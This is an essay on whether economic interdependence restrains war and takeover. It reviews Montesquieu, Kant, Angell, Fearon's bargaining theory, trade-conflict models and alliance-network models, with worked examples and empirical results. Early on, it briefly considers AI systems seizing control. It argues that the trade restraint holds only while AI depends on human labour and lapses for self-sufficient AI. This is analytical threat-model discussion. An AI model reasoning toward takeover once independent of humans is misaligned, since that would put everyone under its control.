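# Economic interdependence as a restraint on war and takeover

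## The claim, its history and the terms it uses

Two sides are economically interdependent when each would suffer a real loss if trade between them stopped. For nearly three centuries, political writers have argued that such interdependence discourages governments from going to war. The thesis that trade and open markets make war between states less likely is now called the commercial peace. A more ambitious version extends it to takeover, in which a state, a small group or AI systems seize lasting control over a country or the world against the will of those ruled.

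In its strongest form, the argument is that a country that seizes the world, or cuts itself off in order to try, gives up the trade that supports its wealth and arms. No country makes everything it uses. Its wealth, and the ships, shells and electronics of its armed forces, depend on ore, fuel, parts and customers abroad. An aggressor loses the suppliers it attacks. It can withdraw from trade beforehand and aim for autarky, an economy that supplies itself, but then it goes to war poorer and worse armed than it would otherwise have been. Victory does not repair the loss, because the conqueror wanted work and exchange from the conquered, and people do both badly when forced.

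Interdependence in this sense means how much each country would lose if trade between them stopped, not how much they trade. Two countries can depend on each other more for a few shiploads of one mineral than for goods worth billions that each could buy or sell elsewhere within a month. The two sides would seldom lose equally.

### Who the loss would restrain

Writers apply this reasoning to three kinds of actor, but it fits some better than others. A state suffers directly when its trade stops, because its factories run short of inputs, its tax receipts fall, and eventually its armed forces run short too. A small group within a state, such as a circle of officers or a ruling family, depends on the same economy but bears only a small part of the loss. The rest falls on people the group does not consult, and the group may be better off firmly in control of a poorer country than out of power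 in a rich one.

AI systems have no treasury or electorate. The argument would apply to them because they currently need people to build their chips, run their power stations and repair both. It would not apply to self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could maintain, reproduce and expand itself without human labour. Evidence about states is therefore weak evidence about groups or AI systems until someone has shown that they would bear the loss from broken economic ties in the same way.

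### Montesquieu, Kant and Angell

Montesquieu gave the idea its classic short form in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He wrote that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace because two nations that trade become "reciprocally dependent". One has an interest in buying and the other in selling, and all unions rest on mutual needs. Rosow (1984), in *Commerce, Power and Justice*, reads him as describing a regular system of independent states, new in European history, whose commerce had made them need one another. Montesquieu did not think commerce unites individuals as it unites nations, and he thought that people who care only for commerce put a price on every act and every virtue. His argument therefore gives no assurance that trade between countries will restrain an ambitious man inside one of them.

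Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens hesitate to go to war when their consent is required, because they must do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who owns the state, rather than merely belonging to it, gives up none of his fine meals or hunting, and can go to war as if to "a pleasure party". Later in the essay, in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, Kant called the spirit of commerce "incompatible with war" and expected it to take hold in every state sooner or later. He reasoned that money is perhaps the most dependable power a government has, so governments will try to prevent wars even without a moral motive.

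In the *First Supplement*, Kant concedes that every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling everyone. The obstacles he names are differences of language and religion and the tendency of laws to lose their force as an empire grows. He did not rely on commerce to prevent world conquest, but expected it to help keep the peace between states that had stayed separate. Kant also saw that a trading people could use its wealth to fight. He wanted to forbid borrowing for foreign quarrels because the English system of public credit amounted to a war chest larger than the treasure of all other states. He thought the guarantee of peace was too uncertain for predicting the future, though good enough to make working for peace a duty.

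Angell (1909), a newspaper manager, gave the fullest statement of the claim in *The Great Illusion*, during the naval race between Britain and Germany. He attacked an assumption he found in both countries, that a nation's prosperity depends on its military power and that a stronger neighbour could therefore enrich itself by conquest. He argued that wealth in an industrial economy rests on loans and contracts, which have value only while people trust one another to honour them. An invader who confiscated property would destroy that trust, and because Europe's financial centres lent to one another, the collapse would spread to the invader's own banks. Ceadel (2015), in *Angell, Ralph Norman*, recounts the best-known illustration, in which a German army that seized all the gold in the Bank of England would cost Germany a thousand times what it took.

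An invader who understood this would leave property with its owners, and so would gain nothing from conquest. Angell argued that annexing Alsace made no ordinary German richer. If Germany annexed Holland, Dutch merchants would still compete with German ones, but from inside the German customs border.

Angell used bond prices as evidence. Belgium's 3 per cent bonds sold at 96 and Germany's at 82, while Norway's 3½ per cents sold at 102 and Russia's at 81. Investors were paying more for the same interest from the weaker state in each pair, and Angell concluded that the wealth of small countries needed no army to protect it. The prices don't fully support that conclusion, because a state that spends little on arms has less need to borrow, and Angell himself counted the lighter burden of armaments among the reasons for the gap. He also conceded that Germany could end Dutch independence if it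 seriously tried, though he thought Dutch property was safe.

Ceadel, in *The founding text of International Relations* (2010), separates this argument about finance from a weaker one that Angell also made, that political control of territory brings no real benefit. Ceadel finds the weaker argument implausible, and inconsistent with Angell's opposition to cuts in arms spending. If holding a province brings no benefit, nobody has an economic reason to pay for its defence.

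In the preface to *The Great Illusion*, Angell calls war futile but expressly denies that it is impossible. Many readers nevertheless took him to have proved it impossible, which is why the First World War became the standard objection to him. Answering critics during the First Balkan War of 1912, he wrote that "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits". *The Fruits of Victory*, his 1921 sequel, reprints a letter of March 1913 in which he called war "extremely likely" and a 1911 newspaper article in which he denied that war must ruin both sides.

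*Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (Wyne, 2014), mostly a defence of Angell, does, however, repeat the journalist Jacob Heilbrunn's claim that Angell said in 1914 that European powers would never fight another war. The quotation is second-hand and hard to reconcile with the letter from the year before. Ceadel considers Angell notably inconsistent as a public figure, so he may have said it, but his books are a safer guide to his theory.

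Angell's predictions are conditional. The futility of war deters only people who recognise it, and Angell expected governments to go on risking war for as long as they believed that conquest was profitable. The sequel adds a condition that matters more for takeover: "if we really need another, our power over him has very definite limits". A conqueror who needs people's labour cannot kill them, and must give them tools and knowledge that they can turn against him. He is under no such restraint towards people he does not need as workers or customers.

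### What a country loses when trade stops

How much one country needs another depends on what it could make alone. For example, countries A and B might each have 100 workers and produce only wheat and coal. In a year, a worker in A can grow 4 tonnes of wheat or dig 4 tonnes of coal, while a worker in B can grow 1 tonne of wheat or dig 2 tonnes of coal. A can still gain by trading wheat for B's coal, even though its workers produce more of both.

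But to produce one more tonne of coal, A must give up a tonne of wheat, while B gives up only half a tonne. Economists therefore say that B has a comparative advantage in coal. By the same arithmetic, A has one in wheat. At first each country supplies itself, with half its workers on each good. When they open trade, B moves all its workers to coal, A moves 20 miners to the fields, and B sells A 80 tonnes of coal for 60 tonnes of wheat.

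| Tonnes per year | A: wheat | A: coal | B: wheat | B: coal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption without trade | 200 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Production with trade | 280 | 120 | 0 | 200 |
| Consumption with trade | 220 | 200 | 60 | 120 |

Without anyone working harder, the two countries together have 30 more tonnes of wheat and 20 more tonnes of coal. These increases are the gains from trade. The price here is three quarters of a tonne of wheat for a tonne of coal, but both countries can gain at any price between half a tonne and one tonne of wheat.

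If a war cuts off the trade and workers move back to their old jobs, A ends up with an eleventh less wheat and the same amount of coal, while B ends up with a sixth less of both. So even a country that is better at producing everything loses by fighting, though much less than its weaker partner. These figures leave out the first months, before workers have moved. When the border closes, B is producing 200 tonnes of coal a year and no wheat, so a loss that later settles at a sixth can begin as a famine. Angell used the same two goods to point out that a miner cannot grow a crop in a week. The example is also mild because each country can produce both goods. If A had no coal of its own and could not make steel without it, coal's share of A's trade would not indicate how much damage the war would do.

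### Why a costly war still needs explaining

The prospect of large losses does not reliably prevent war, since wars have always brought such losses and governments still fight them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made this the central puzzle, and its answer has shaped most later work on the subject. A small example shows the core of that answer.

Suppose A and B dispute a province worth 100 in some common unit. Both believe that A would win a war for it with probability 0.7, and that fighting would cost A 10 and B 15. On average, then, war is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to A and 30 − 15 = 15 to B. Both do better than by fighting if they divide the province or its revenue so that A gets between 60 and 85, for example with 75 for A and 25 for B. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *a* and *b* as shares of the prize, both sides prefer to war any settlement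 that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. That range is *a* + *b* wide, which is the combined cost of the war, so such a settlement exists whenever fighting costs anything.

For this reason Fearon rejected some familiar explanations as incomplete. Even when a government expects to gain more from war than it loses, and no world authority can stop it, there is still a bargain that both sides would prefer to war. A complete explanation has to identify what kept them from reaching that bargain.

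He found two answers convincing. One is private information. A government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it has a motive to exaggerate both to get a better deal. If B has a secret weapon and puts A's chance of winning at only 0.4, B will now concede at most 55, while A, unaware of the weapon, holds out for at least 60. B cannot convince A by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

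The other is a commitment problem, where one side would later have a reason to break the bargain. Suppose A is growing fast and will be almost sure of victory in ten years. It can promise B a quarter of the province today, but nothing will make it keep the promise then, so B may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon argued that preventive war results from this inability to commit, and that a shift in power is not enough to explain it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both explanations to the period before one state develops superhuman AI, and gives more weight to the commitment problem. Fearon allowed for a third explanation, that the sides cannot divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He thought it weaker because states can usually add a payment or bring in another issue.

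Erik Gartzke objected in *War Is in the Error Term* that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. In his view, explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon himself stated a narrower limit. His reasoning treats each state as a single actor and sets aside wars that occur because leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he considered this cause very important in practice. Kant's ruler is such a leader, and so is almost anyone planning to seize power with a small group.

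In the bargaining view, the loss of trade raises the cost of fighting and so widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. But trade does not by itself make a government's promises credible or its army's strength clear to a rival.

### What the claim turns on

Whether trade restrains a would-be conqueror depends on how large the loss of trade would be, who would bear it, and how much of it the aggressor could avoid. Country A could live without an eleventh of its wheat, but Country B could not live for long without any. If the miners go hungry and the president does not, the government may not be deterred by a loss that would deter the country as a whole. Some aggressors can avoid much of the loss by stockpiling, trading through neutral countries, or learning to make what they used to import.

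How long the loss lasts also matters. A government that expects its customers back within two years, or expects to own the mines by then, may accept the loss in the meantime. Takeover differs from most wars because the prize is lasting control, so whoever expects to win it can weigh even a severe temporary loss against an indefinite gain.

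## How the loss of trade changes the decision to fight

Fearon's argument implies that two governments have more room to settle when they would lose more by fighting, but it does not give the probability that they will settle. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) built a model that does. They used it to explain why wars between states had not become rarer as world trade grew. They concluded that trade with a rival makes war with that rival less likely, while trade with other countries makes it more likely.

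### How talks break down

The model begins with a dispute between two countries, for instance over a border or a minority. Martin and colleagues explain only why some disputes end in war, not why they arise. The two governments first settle on a way of negotiating. Each then privately learns something about how it would fare in a war, such as the strength of its army, the damage it would suffer, or how much hardship its citizens would tolerate. War always leaves the two countries worse off in total, but one of them may expect to do better by fighting than by keeping the peace. When one side's prospects in a war are better, the other's tend to be worse, because the winner's gains in territory or prestige are partly the loser's losses.

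Each government then announces what it expects to get from war. If the two claims add up to no more than the countries would together have in peace, each receives what it claimed plus half of what is left over. If they add up to more, the talks end and the countries fight. Either government can also leave the talks at any point, since nobody can force a sovereign state to keep negotiating.

A government that claims more gets a better deal if talks succeed, but makes them more likely to fail. Martin and colleagues calculated the claim that best balances these two effects. Suppose the countries have 100 to share in peace, and either could get as little as nothing from war. Each government's best claim is 25 plus two thirds of what it truly expects from war. If both expect 36, both claim 49, and they split the 100 evenly. If both expect 40, both claim about 52, which adds up to more than 100,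 so they fight. They end up with 80 between them, when an even split would have given them 50 each. In this example, talks fail whenever the true expectations add up to more than 75, although peace is worth 100.

Martin and colleagues prove that no other way of negotiating does better on average, as long as either side is free to leave. An authority that could hold both governments to the outcome could get them to agree every time, by using what each side knows about its own prospects as a clue to the other's. No such authority exists, and they doubt that even the United Nations could serve as one.

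### The equation and its limits

From these steps Martin and colleagues derive the chance that a dispute escalates to war:

Pr(escalation) = 1 − [(Uᴾᵢ + Uᴾⱼ) − (Uᵂᵢ + Uᵂⱼ)]² / (4V² · Uᵂᵢ · Uᵂⱼ)

Uᴾᵢ and Uᴾⱼ are the payoffs of countries *i* and *j* in peace, measured by what a typical citizen consumes. Uᵂᵢ and Uᵂⱼ are their payoffs in war, before any adjustment for private information. V measures how far private information could move a country's war payoff, so a larger V means each government knows less about the other. The expression in square brackets is the combined loss from war. Escalation becomes less likely as that loss grows and more likely as V grows.

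Suppose V is 0.2 and the countries are equal. Each would have 1 in war and 1.16 in peace. Their combined loss from war is 2.32 − 2 = 0.32, and its square is 0.1024. The denominator is 4 × 0.04 × 1 × 1 = 0.16. Dividing 0.1024 by 0.16 gives a 64 per cent chance of peace, and so a 36 per cent chance of war.

If the two countries trade more with each other, their peace payoffs rise but their war payoffs stay the same, because war would stop the extra trade. If they then find other partners who would keep trading with them during a war, their war payoffs rise too. Trade with these partners would also make them richer in peace, but the table leaves that out to keep the arithmetic simple.

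| | Peace payoff, each | War payoff, each | Combined loss | Chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 36% |
| More trade with each other | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 10% |
| More trade with others as well | 1.19 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 40% |

A modest cushion from third countries is enough to undo all the restraint that came from trade with the rival.

The equation works only over a narrow range because the model requires peace to be better for the two countries together, however good their private news about war. With war payoffs of 1 and V at 0.2, the combined loss from war must be more than 0.3. Once the loss reaches 0.4, talks never fail. The chance of escalation therefore lies between zero and about 44 per cent. Peace payoffs of 1.15 give exactly the upper limit. Peace payoffs of 1.10 would give 75 per cent, and peace payoffs of 1.15 with war payoffs of 1.05 would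 give about 77 per cent. These last two results move in the expected directions, but they are out of range because in some cases the countries would be better off fighting and would have no bargain to miss.

The range also depends on whether the war payoffs are averages or the lowest payoffs each side might get. Martin and colleagues call them averages, but the steps in their appendix lead to the equation only if they are the lowest payoffs. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) defines them as the lowest payoffs in a newer version of the model, and the example here does the same. The 2008 appendix also contains a stricter condition, which is probably a slip because the equation would never give a positive chance of war under it.

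### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

To connect the payoffs to trade, Martin and colleagues use a standard model in which every country makes its own varieties of goods and people are better off with more variety. War destroys part of both belligerents' output. It also makes trade between them more expensive, and perhaps their trade with other countries too. For two countries of equal size, and in slightly simplified notation, the chance of escalation becomes:

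Pr(escalation) = 1 − (1/V²) · [σλ/(σ − 1) + *t* · *b* − (λ/(σ − 1) − *s*) · *m*]²

λ is the share of output that war destroys, and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one variety with another. The cost of trading rises by *t* with the enemy and by *s* with everyone else. Imports as a share of income are *b* from the rival and *m* from all other countries.

The terms in square brackets are again the loss from war, which now has three parts. The first is the destruction, which would happen even without trade. The second grows with *b*, or bilateral dependence, because the more a country buys from its rival, the more it loses when that trade becomes expensive. The third grows with *m*, or multilateral openness, and reduces the loss as long as *s* is small. War makes home-produced goods and the rival's goods scarce, which does less harm to a country that already buys much of what it consumes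 from other countries.

In the coal and wheat example, Country B lost a sixth of its consumption when war cut it off from Country A. If B also sold coal to a third country and bought wheat there, it could make up part of that loss, and its government would have less reason to give way in a quarrel with A.

Trade with third countries softens the loss of trade with an enemy only where foreign goods can replace one another. If B's steelworks needs ore from A and machine parts from C, the parts are useless without the ore. Martin and colleagues accept that in such cases, more trade with third countries may make war less likely. Their model cannot handle goods that are needed together, as they are in much of modern manufacturing.

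The war must also cause little disruption to trade with neutral countries, and the limit in the 2008 model is strict. Martin and colleagues cite estimates of σ centred on about 8. With that value, trade with neutrals would cushion a war that destroyed 13 per cent of output only if the war raised the cost of that trade by less than about 1.9 per cent. For a war between the United States and China, Mayer and colleagues assume a 13 per cent fall in output and a 2.6 per cent rise in those costs. In the 2008 model, trade with neutrals would then add to the loss. In the simplest form of Mayer and colleagues' own model, the damage need only exceed the disruption, as it does with these figures. Whether trade with third countries encourages war in theory therefore depends partly on the model of trade.

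### One neighbour or the whole world

Globalization increases trade with rivals and with everyone else at once. Martin and colleagues represent it as an equal fall in trade costs between all countries, in a world of *R* identical ones. War between any two of them becomes more likely if

(λ/(σ − 1) − *s*) · (*R* − 2) > *t*

The left side grows with the number of third countries, *R* − 2. With many trading partners, a country depends less on any one rival, and this outweighs the growth in its trade with that rival. If *R* is 2, there are no third countries and the left side is zero, so more trade can only increase the economic loss from war. Martin and colleagues apply this second case to two coalitions that divide the world between them. They conclude that globalization makes local wars more likely and world wars less likely. They could test only the prediction about local wars, because the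 period they studied contains no world war. In a 2007 draft, they warned that their paper "should not be interpreted as suggesting that trade globalization leads to war", because world wars do the most harm.

A country that attacks one neighbour can keep its other suppliers, and the more it trades with them, the less it loses by attacking. If it attacks every country at once, it puts all its foreign trade at risk. By this reasoning, the argument that trade deters a country from fighting the whole world is stronger than the argument that trade deters two trading partners from fighting each other, and becomes stronger as trade grows.

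But a would-be conqueror could take its neighbours one at a time while the rest of the world goes on trading with it. Each step would then be a local war, and globalization reduces the loss of trade from such wars. In the model, third countries are neutral, so it gives no reason for them to stop trading or join in. The deterrent against world conquest depends on these countries acting together early enough.

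When countries in each of two coalitions trade among themselves, only the trade between the coalitions would deter them from fighting each other. An aggressor that moves its trade into its own coalition before attacking will lose less when its remaining outside trade is cut off, however open the world economy was a decade earlier.

### What the data show

Earlier studies disagreed about whether countries that trade more with each other fight less, and none had tested the two kinds of trade against each other in this way. Martin and colleagues used data from the Correlates of War project, which records conflicts between states. They counted a militarized dispute whenever one state displayed or used force against another, or went to war with it. Their cases range from Togo closing its border with Ghana in 1994 to the Six-Day War. The data contain one observation per country pair per year from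 1950 to 2000. Of the 536,381 observations, 2,390 (0.45 per cent) involved a dispute, and 453 of those were wars, in which at least 1,000 military personnel died.

They first checked that conflict disrupts trade as the model requires. In the year of a dispute, trade between the two sides was 22 to 38 per cent below what their size, distance and other ties would predict, depending on the method, and it took about 17 years to recover fully. Countries that fought in this period mostly kept their other trading partners. Their exports to other countries did not change measurably, and their imports from them fell by about 5 per cent at most. Since most of the disputes were small, this is weak evidence about how the world would treat a country trying to conquer it.

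It was harder to show that trade affects conflict and not only the reverse. Martin and colleagues compared conflict in each year with trade four years earlier, controlling for factors including distance, alliances, democracy and past disputes. Both kinds of trade had the predicted effects, mainly among close neighbours, though the effect of trade with the rival was only weakly significant.

Old enemies may trade little and fight often for the same underlying reason, and comparing different pairs of countries would make this look like an effect of trade. Martin and colleagues therefore added country-pair fixed effects to compare each pair only with itself in other years. More trade with other countries was still associated with more conflict, but the effect of trade between the two countries disappeared. They attributed this to poor records of trade between hostile countries, which would hide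 a real effect.

They then used two instruments, which are variables that change how much countries trade but have no other influence on whether they fight. The first was a European scheme that opened a large market to poor countries by lowering tariffs, for reasons that had little to do with quarrels between neighbours. The second was a pair's remoteness from large economies, which changes as third countries grow. With these instruments, and still comparing each pair with itself, both effects appeared as predicted and were statistically significant.

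This is the paper's best evidence that trade with a rival restrains countries from war, but it has weaknesses. In the yearly data, remote pairs unexpectedly traded more with the rest of the world. A third country's growth might affect the risk of war directly, for example by making that country a more useful ally. To keep the tariff instrument valid, Martin and colleagues dropped every country that had granted such preferences, including the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union. The instrumented results therefore offer little evidence about most of the rich countries that could best afford a large war.

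To show the size of the effects, Martin and colleagues estimated the chance of a dispute in 2000 between two countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, then recalculated it with trade at its 1970 level.

| Trade with each other | Trade with everyone else | Chance of a dispute in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
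| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

On these estimates, thirty years of globalization raised the chance of a dispute between neighbours from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent, an increase of about a fifth. Martin and colleagues compare this to the effect of erasing twenty years of peaceful relations. Among countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, the effect was close to zero. These figures come from the first comparison, which used no fixed effects or instruments, so any lasting difference between friendly and hostile pairs of countries that the controls missed could distort them.

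### How much of the cost of war is trade

Mayer and colleagues applied the newer version of the model to the United States and China. They estimated that the opportunity cost of war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4 per cent of real consumption. Only about 1.3 percentage points of that came from the loss of trade, and nearly all the rest came from the general damage that a conventional war does to production. In a war between two very large economies, which make most of what they consume, losing trade adds about a tenth to an already high cost.

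That tenth can still matter when a dispute is close to the point where talks fail. Mayer and colleagues simulated a 25 per cent rise in the cost of bringing Chinese goods into the United States, starting from 2018, and the chance of a peaceful settlement fell by about 3 percentage points. They call this the fragmentation paradox, because a government that cuts its dependence on a rival to suffer less in a war also makes the war more likely. The size of the effect depends on their assumption that talks in 2018 were only just certain to succeed, which they made because they could not measure how well Washington and Beijing understand each other's intentions.

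A balanced trade relationship and a lopsided one can be equally peaceful if the two countries' combined loss from war is the same. When dependence is unequal, however, the country that would lose more from war makes the larger concession to avoid it, according to the 2025 model. The model's estimates put China's concession in the mid-1990s at the equivalent of 0.2 per cent of American consumption. By 2015 this had shrunk to nothing as American dependence on China grew.

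### Leaders who escape the cost and winners who keep the gains

In the 2008 model, leaders care about the typical citizen. Martin and colleagues exclude leaders who leave the costs of war to others because it is unclear how more trade would change such leaders' calculations. Fearon also excludes these leaders. This is a fair reason to simplify a model, but the results cannot be used to predict the behavior of a ruler unaffected by the loss of trade.

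In an appendix, Mayer and colleagues add an autocrat who gets a personal reward from war. The chance of peace in their model is the ratio of the combined loss to a measure of private information, squared. If the loss is 0.38 and that measure is 0.40, talks fail about 10 per cent of the time. A personal reward of 0.04 offsets part of the loss and raises the chance of failure to about 28 per cent. The other country must also concede more to keep the peace. If the reward is large enough, no concession the other country would accept can satisfy the autocrat, and war becomes unavoidable. The model still assumes that the autocrat weighs the nation's whole loss against his reward, which many rulers would not do.

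Martin and colleagues also assume that war only damages trade and never transfers it to the winner. They note in a footnote that if the winner could impose terms of trade in its own favor, more trade might make an attack more tempting. In another extension, Mayer and colleagues let the winner take a contested prize, such as a territory or a waterway. This leaves the chance of war unchanged, because one side's expected gain is the other's expected loss, and the better-armed country receives a larger concession in peacetime.

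That result applies to a prize of fixed value that the countries contest once. A government that gains lasting control over its rival can also set the terms of every later exchange with it. A peaceful bargain worth as much as that control would depend on promises about the distant future, which would raise Fearon's commitment problem. Neither model includes that problem, since in both, war results only from what the governments hide from each other.

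## How trading partners come to defend one another

Third countries often fight in real wars, although they stay neutral in the model of Martin and colleagues. Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, found that 40 per cent of the wars between 1823 and 2003 with over 1,000 casualties involved more than two countries. An aspiring conqueror therefore faces both its target and every other country that would lose if the target fell, and trade adds to the number of those countries. Jackson and Nei modelled how these groups of defenders form and what keeps them together.

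### Who can attack and who can defend

Each country in the model has a military strength, and some pairs of countries have alliances. A country can lead an attack with any of its allies. The target's allies defend it, apart from those that join the attackers, and allies of allies stay out. If the attackers' combined strength is M(C) and the defenders' is M(C′), the attack succeeds when

M(C) > γ · M(C′)

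γ measures the advantage of defence. If γ is 1.5, the attackers need more than one and a half times the defenders' strength. Its value can differ from one war to another, to allow for oceans, mountains or nuclear weapons. A country is vulnerable if some group that is able to attack it would win.

Jackson and Nei call a network of alliances war-stable if it meets three conditions:

- No country is vulnerable.
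- No two countries could form a new alliance and then, with their allies, conquer someone else.
- No country could drop an alliance and still be safe. Alliances cost something to maintain, so governments give up those they do not need.

### Why alliances fall apart without trade

Suppose there are four equally strong countries, P, Q, R and S, and γ is 1. P is allied with Q, and R with S. No country is vulnerable, because no attacker can bring more strength than the defenders have. Both alliances are necessary, since P without Q would lose to R and S by two to one. But Q and R can form a new alliance and attack P. P's only ally is then on the other side, so P loses by two to one.

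Other arrangements of the four countries fail too:

| Alliances | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| None | Any two countries can ally and conquer a third |
| P–Q and R–S | Q and R can ally and conquer P |
| A ring: P–Q, Q–R, R–S, S–P | R can lead Q and S against P, three to one |
| Every possible pair | Any three countries can conquer the fourth |

A stronger defence does not help. Suppose five countries form a ring, each allied with its two neighbours, and γ is 1.5. R can lead Q and S against P, but P and its remaining ally T hold them off. P needs both of its allies for this. R can then offer T an alliance, which leaves P alone against four. P could survive that only if γ were at least 4, but a country that easy to defend needs no allies and would drop them.

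The same thing happens in any network. If P needs its alliance with Q, some group would conquer P if Q didn't defend it. That group can offer Q an alliance and a share of the spoils, and once Q accepts, P falls. Jackson and Nei used this argument to prove that with three or more countries, no network containing any alliances is war-stable, whatever the countries' strengths or the value of γ. Peace is stable only without alliances, and only if even the weakest country can hold off the two strongest together.

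### How trade restores stability

When allies also trade, a government has a reason to keep an alliance it does not need for defence. It also has a reason not to help conquer an ally, because it would lose a trading partner. In the version of the model that includes trade, a country joins an attack only if its share of the spoils makes up for the trade it would lose.

Suppose P, Q, R and S all have alliances with one another and γ is again 1. Conquering P would yield spoils of 12, or 4 for each of the three attackers, but each would lose 7 from no longer trading with P. They therefore have no reason to attack, even though they could win. If P's oilfields raised the spoils to 24, each attacker would get 8 and they would attack.

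Trade can also protect a country against attackers who would profit from conquering it. Suppose that each country in a larger world trades and is allied with ten others, and that no two countries have more than two partners in common. The most dangerous attack that a new alliance could make possible would involve 11 countries, including four of the target's own allies. The target and its other six allies would defend against them. If γ, the ratio of attacking to defending strength that attackers must exceed to win, is at least 11/7, or about 1.6, the attack fails no matter how much the attackers stood to gain. Without trade, governments would already have dropped some of those ten alliances.

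If losing a partner costs a country at least half of the total spoils, partners can overlap freely and γ need only be 11/9, or about 1.2. γ must still exceed 1 because two of the target's partners might ally with each other, each replacing the trade it was about to lose. With only three partners each, γ would have to be 2, so having more partners makes a country easier to defend even if each partner is no stronger.

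Martin and colleagues found that trade with third countries makes war more likely, but that effect depends on those countries staying neutral. Here a target's trading partners can become its defenders, so there is no contradiction.

### Alliances and wars since 1816

Jackson and Nei compared these results with historical records of alliances and wars. They counted pacts that promised joint attack, defence or consultation.

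| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 0.695 (1816–1950) | 0.949 (after 1950) |
| Wars per pair of countries per year | 0.00056 (1820–1959) | 0.00005 (1960–2000) |
| Wars per country per year | 0.012 (1820–1959) | 0.004 (1960–2000) |

Alliances became denser and more durable while wars became rarer, as the model would predict if trade had grown enough. But the tenfold fall in wars per pair of countries exaggerates the change. There were 23 states in 1816 and 192 in 2003, so the number of possible pairs rose from 253 to 18,336, and most of the new pairs, such as Bolivia and Botswana, were never likely to fight. Wars per country fell only threefold. Harrison and Wolf (2011) found that wars had become steadily more frequent since 1870, and linked this to the growing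 number of sovereign states.

The timing of changes in trade volume also fits the decline in war poorly. Wars per pair of countries fall just as steeply if the later period starts in 1950, even though exports were only 7.1 per cent of world output that year, compared with 11.9 per cent in 1913 and 11.7 per cent in 1973. The number of trading partners fits better. According to Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade*, the average country had about three partners in 1870 and later had between 17 and 34, depending on the definition.

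Jackson and Nei estimated that, from 1950 to 2000, each additional trading partner cut a country's odds of being at war by about 8 per cent, and ten more cut them by over half. The estimate is only weakly statistically significant, and it is not significant when they compare each country only with itself over time.

Peace and alliances also cause trade. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* cites an estimate that NATO membership raises trade between two countries by 12 to 27 per cent in the long run. An article in War on the Rocks argues that France and Germany created their coal and steel community because they already wanted peace. Some of the correlation between trade, alliances and peace must therefore come from causation in the opposite direction to the model's.

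### Other explanations of the peace since 1945

Nuclear weapons arrived just before wars became rarer. Kenneth Waltz was the leading proponent of the view that these weapons kept the peace (Andrew Mack, *A More Secure World?*, Cato Unbound, 2011). If two countries can each retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither can expect to gain by starting a war.

Jackson and Nei reply that their proof covers nuclear weapons because it holds for any distribution of strength and any defensive advantage. In their model, nuclear weapons could keep the peace without trade only if every country had them, and then countries would not form alliances. But few countries have nuclear weapons, alliances are numerous, and many countries without nuclear weapons live in relative peace. They conclude that something other than nuclear weapons must be holding the alliances together.

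This is a good answer to the claim that nuclear weapons explain the whole pattern, but not to the narrower claim that they kept the great powers from fighting one another. It also does not show that the missing element is trade. Jackson and Nei write in one place that the model needs "trade, or some other consideration", and in another that trade is a necessary condition. The first statement is correct, because any lasting reason to value an ally, including a shared ideology or a common fear of the Soviet Union, would have the same effect in the equations.

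The proof also assumes that governments look only one step ahead, so Q helps R conquer P without considering whether R will attack Q next. Cai and Kimya (2023), in *Stability of alliance networks*, let governments foresee further fighting and found that peaceful networks can then exist without any trade. In these networks, the countries are divided into two blocs. Each country avoids attacking the other bloc because it fears the fighting that would follow within its own, and avoids attacking members of its own bloc because it fears a war with the other.

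Nuclear weapons may also not have been essential to peace among the great powers. These powers went 39 years without a war among themselves from 1815 and 43 years from 1871, according to *Is War Declining*, an essay on a book by Azar Gat. John Mueller thinks the destructive power of modern conventional weapons and the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to prevent war, according to Mack's summary in Cato Unbound's *Some Final Responses* (2011). If Mueller is right, this weakens the case for trade as much as the case for nuclear weapons.

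Democracy spread in the same decades, and democracies rarely fight one another. But Jackson and Nei cite studies in which this is true only of economically developed democracies, and poor democracies are more likely to fight each other than other countries are. They take this as a sign that trade matters more than the form of government. However, developed countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides trade, so several other explanations fit these results equally well.

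The effects of American power are harder to separate from those of trade. In Cato Unbound's *Don't Discount Hegemony* (2011), John Owen suggests that American power may explain both the open world economy and the decline in deaths from political violence. Mack finds the idea interesting but very hard to prove, and *International War* attributes the peace to a general aversion to war that did not depend on the United States. If Owen is right, trade may still have restrained aggressors, but only while the United States was willing to keep markets open.

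### Whether third parties come to the rescue

Jackson and Nei assume that allies will defend a country whenever they can do so successfully. They extend this to major trading partners without a formal alliance, and give the American defence of Kuwait against Iraq as an example. The example supports the idea that trading partners will fight for one another, but not the idea that the prospect of their help deters attack, because Iraq invaded anyway.

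A formal alliance is a poor guide to who will fight. *Extended Trade Dependence, Alliance Network Centrality, and Conflict Initiation* (Li and Yang, 2025) cites a study in which states with defence pacts came to their allies' aid in 81 per cent of cases between 1816 and 1944, but in 7 per cent between 1945 and 2016. These figures may exaggerate the decline, because they leave out attacks that pacts deterred and so consist mainly of cases in which the aggressor expected the victim's allies to stay out.

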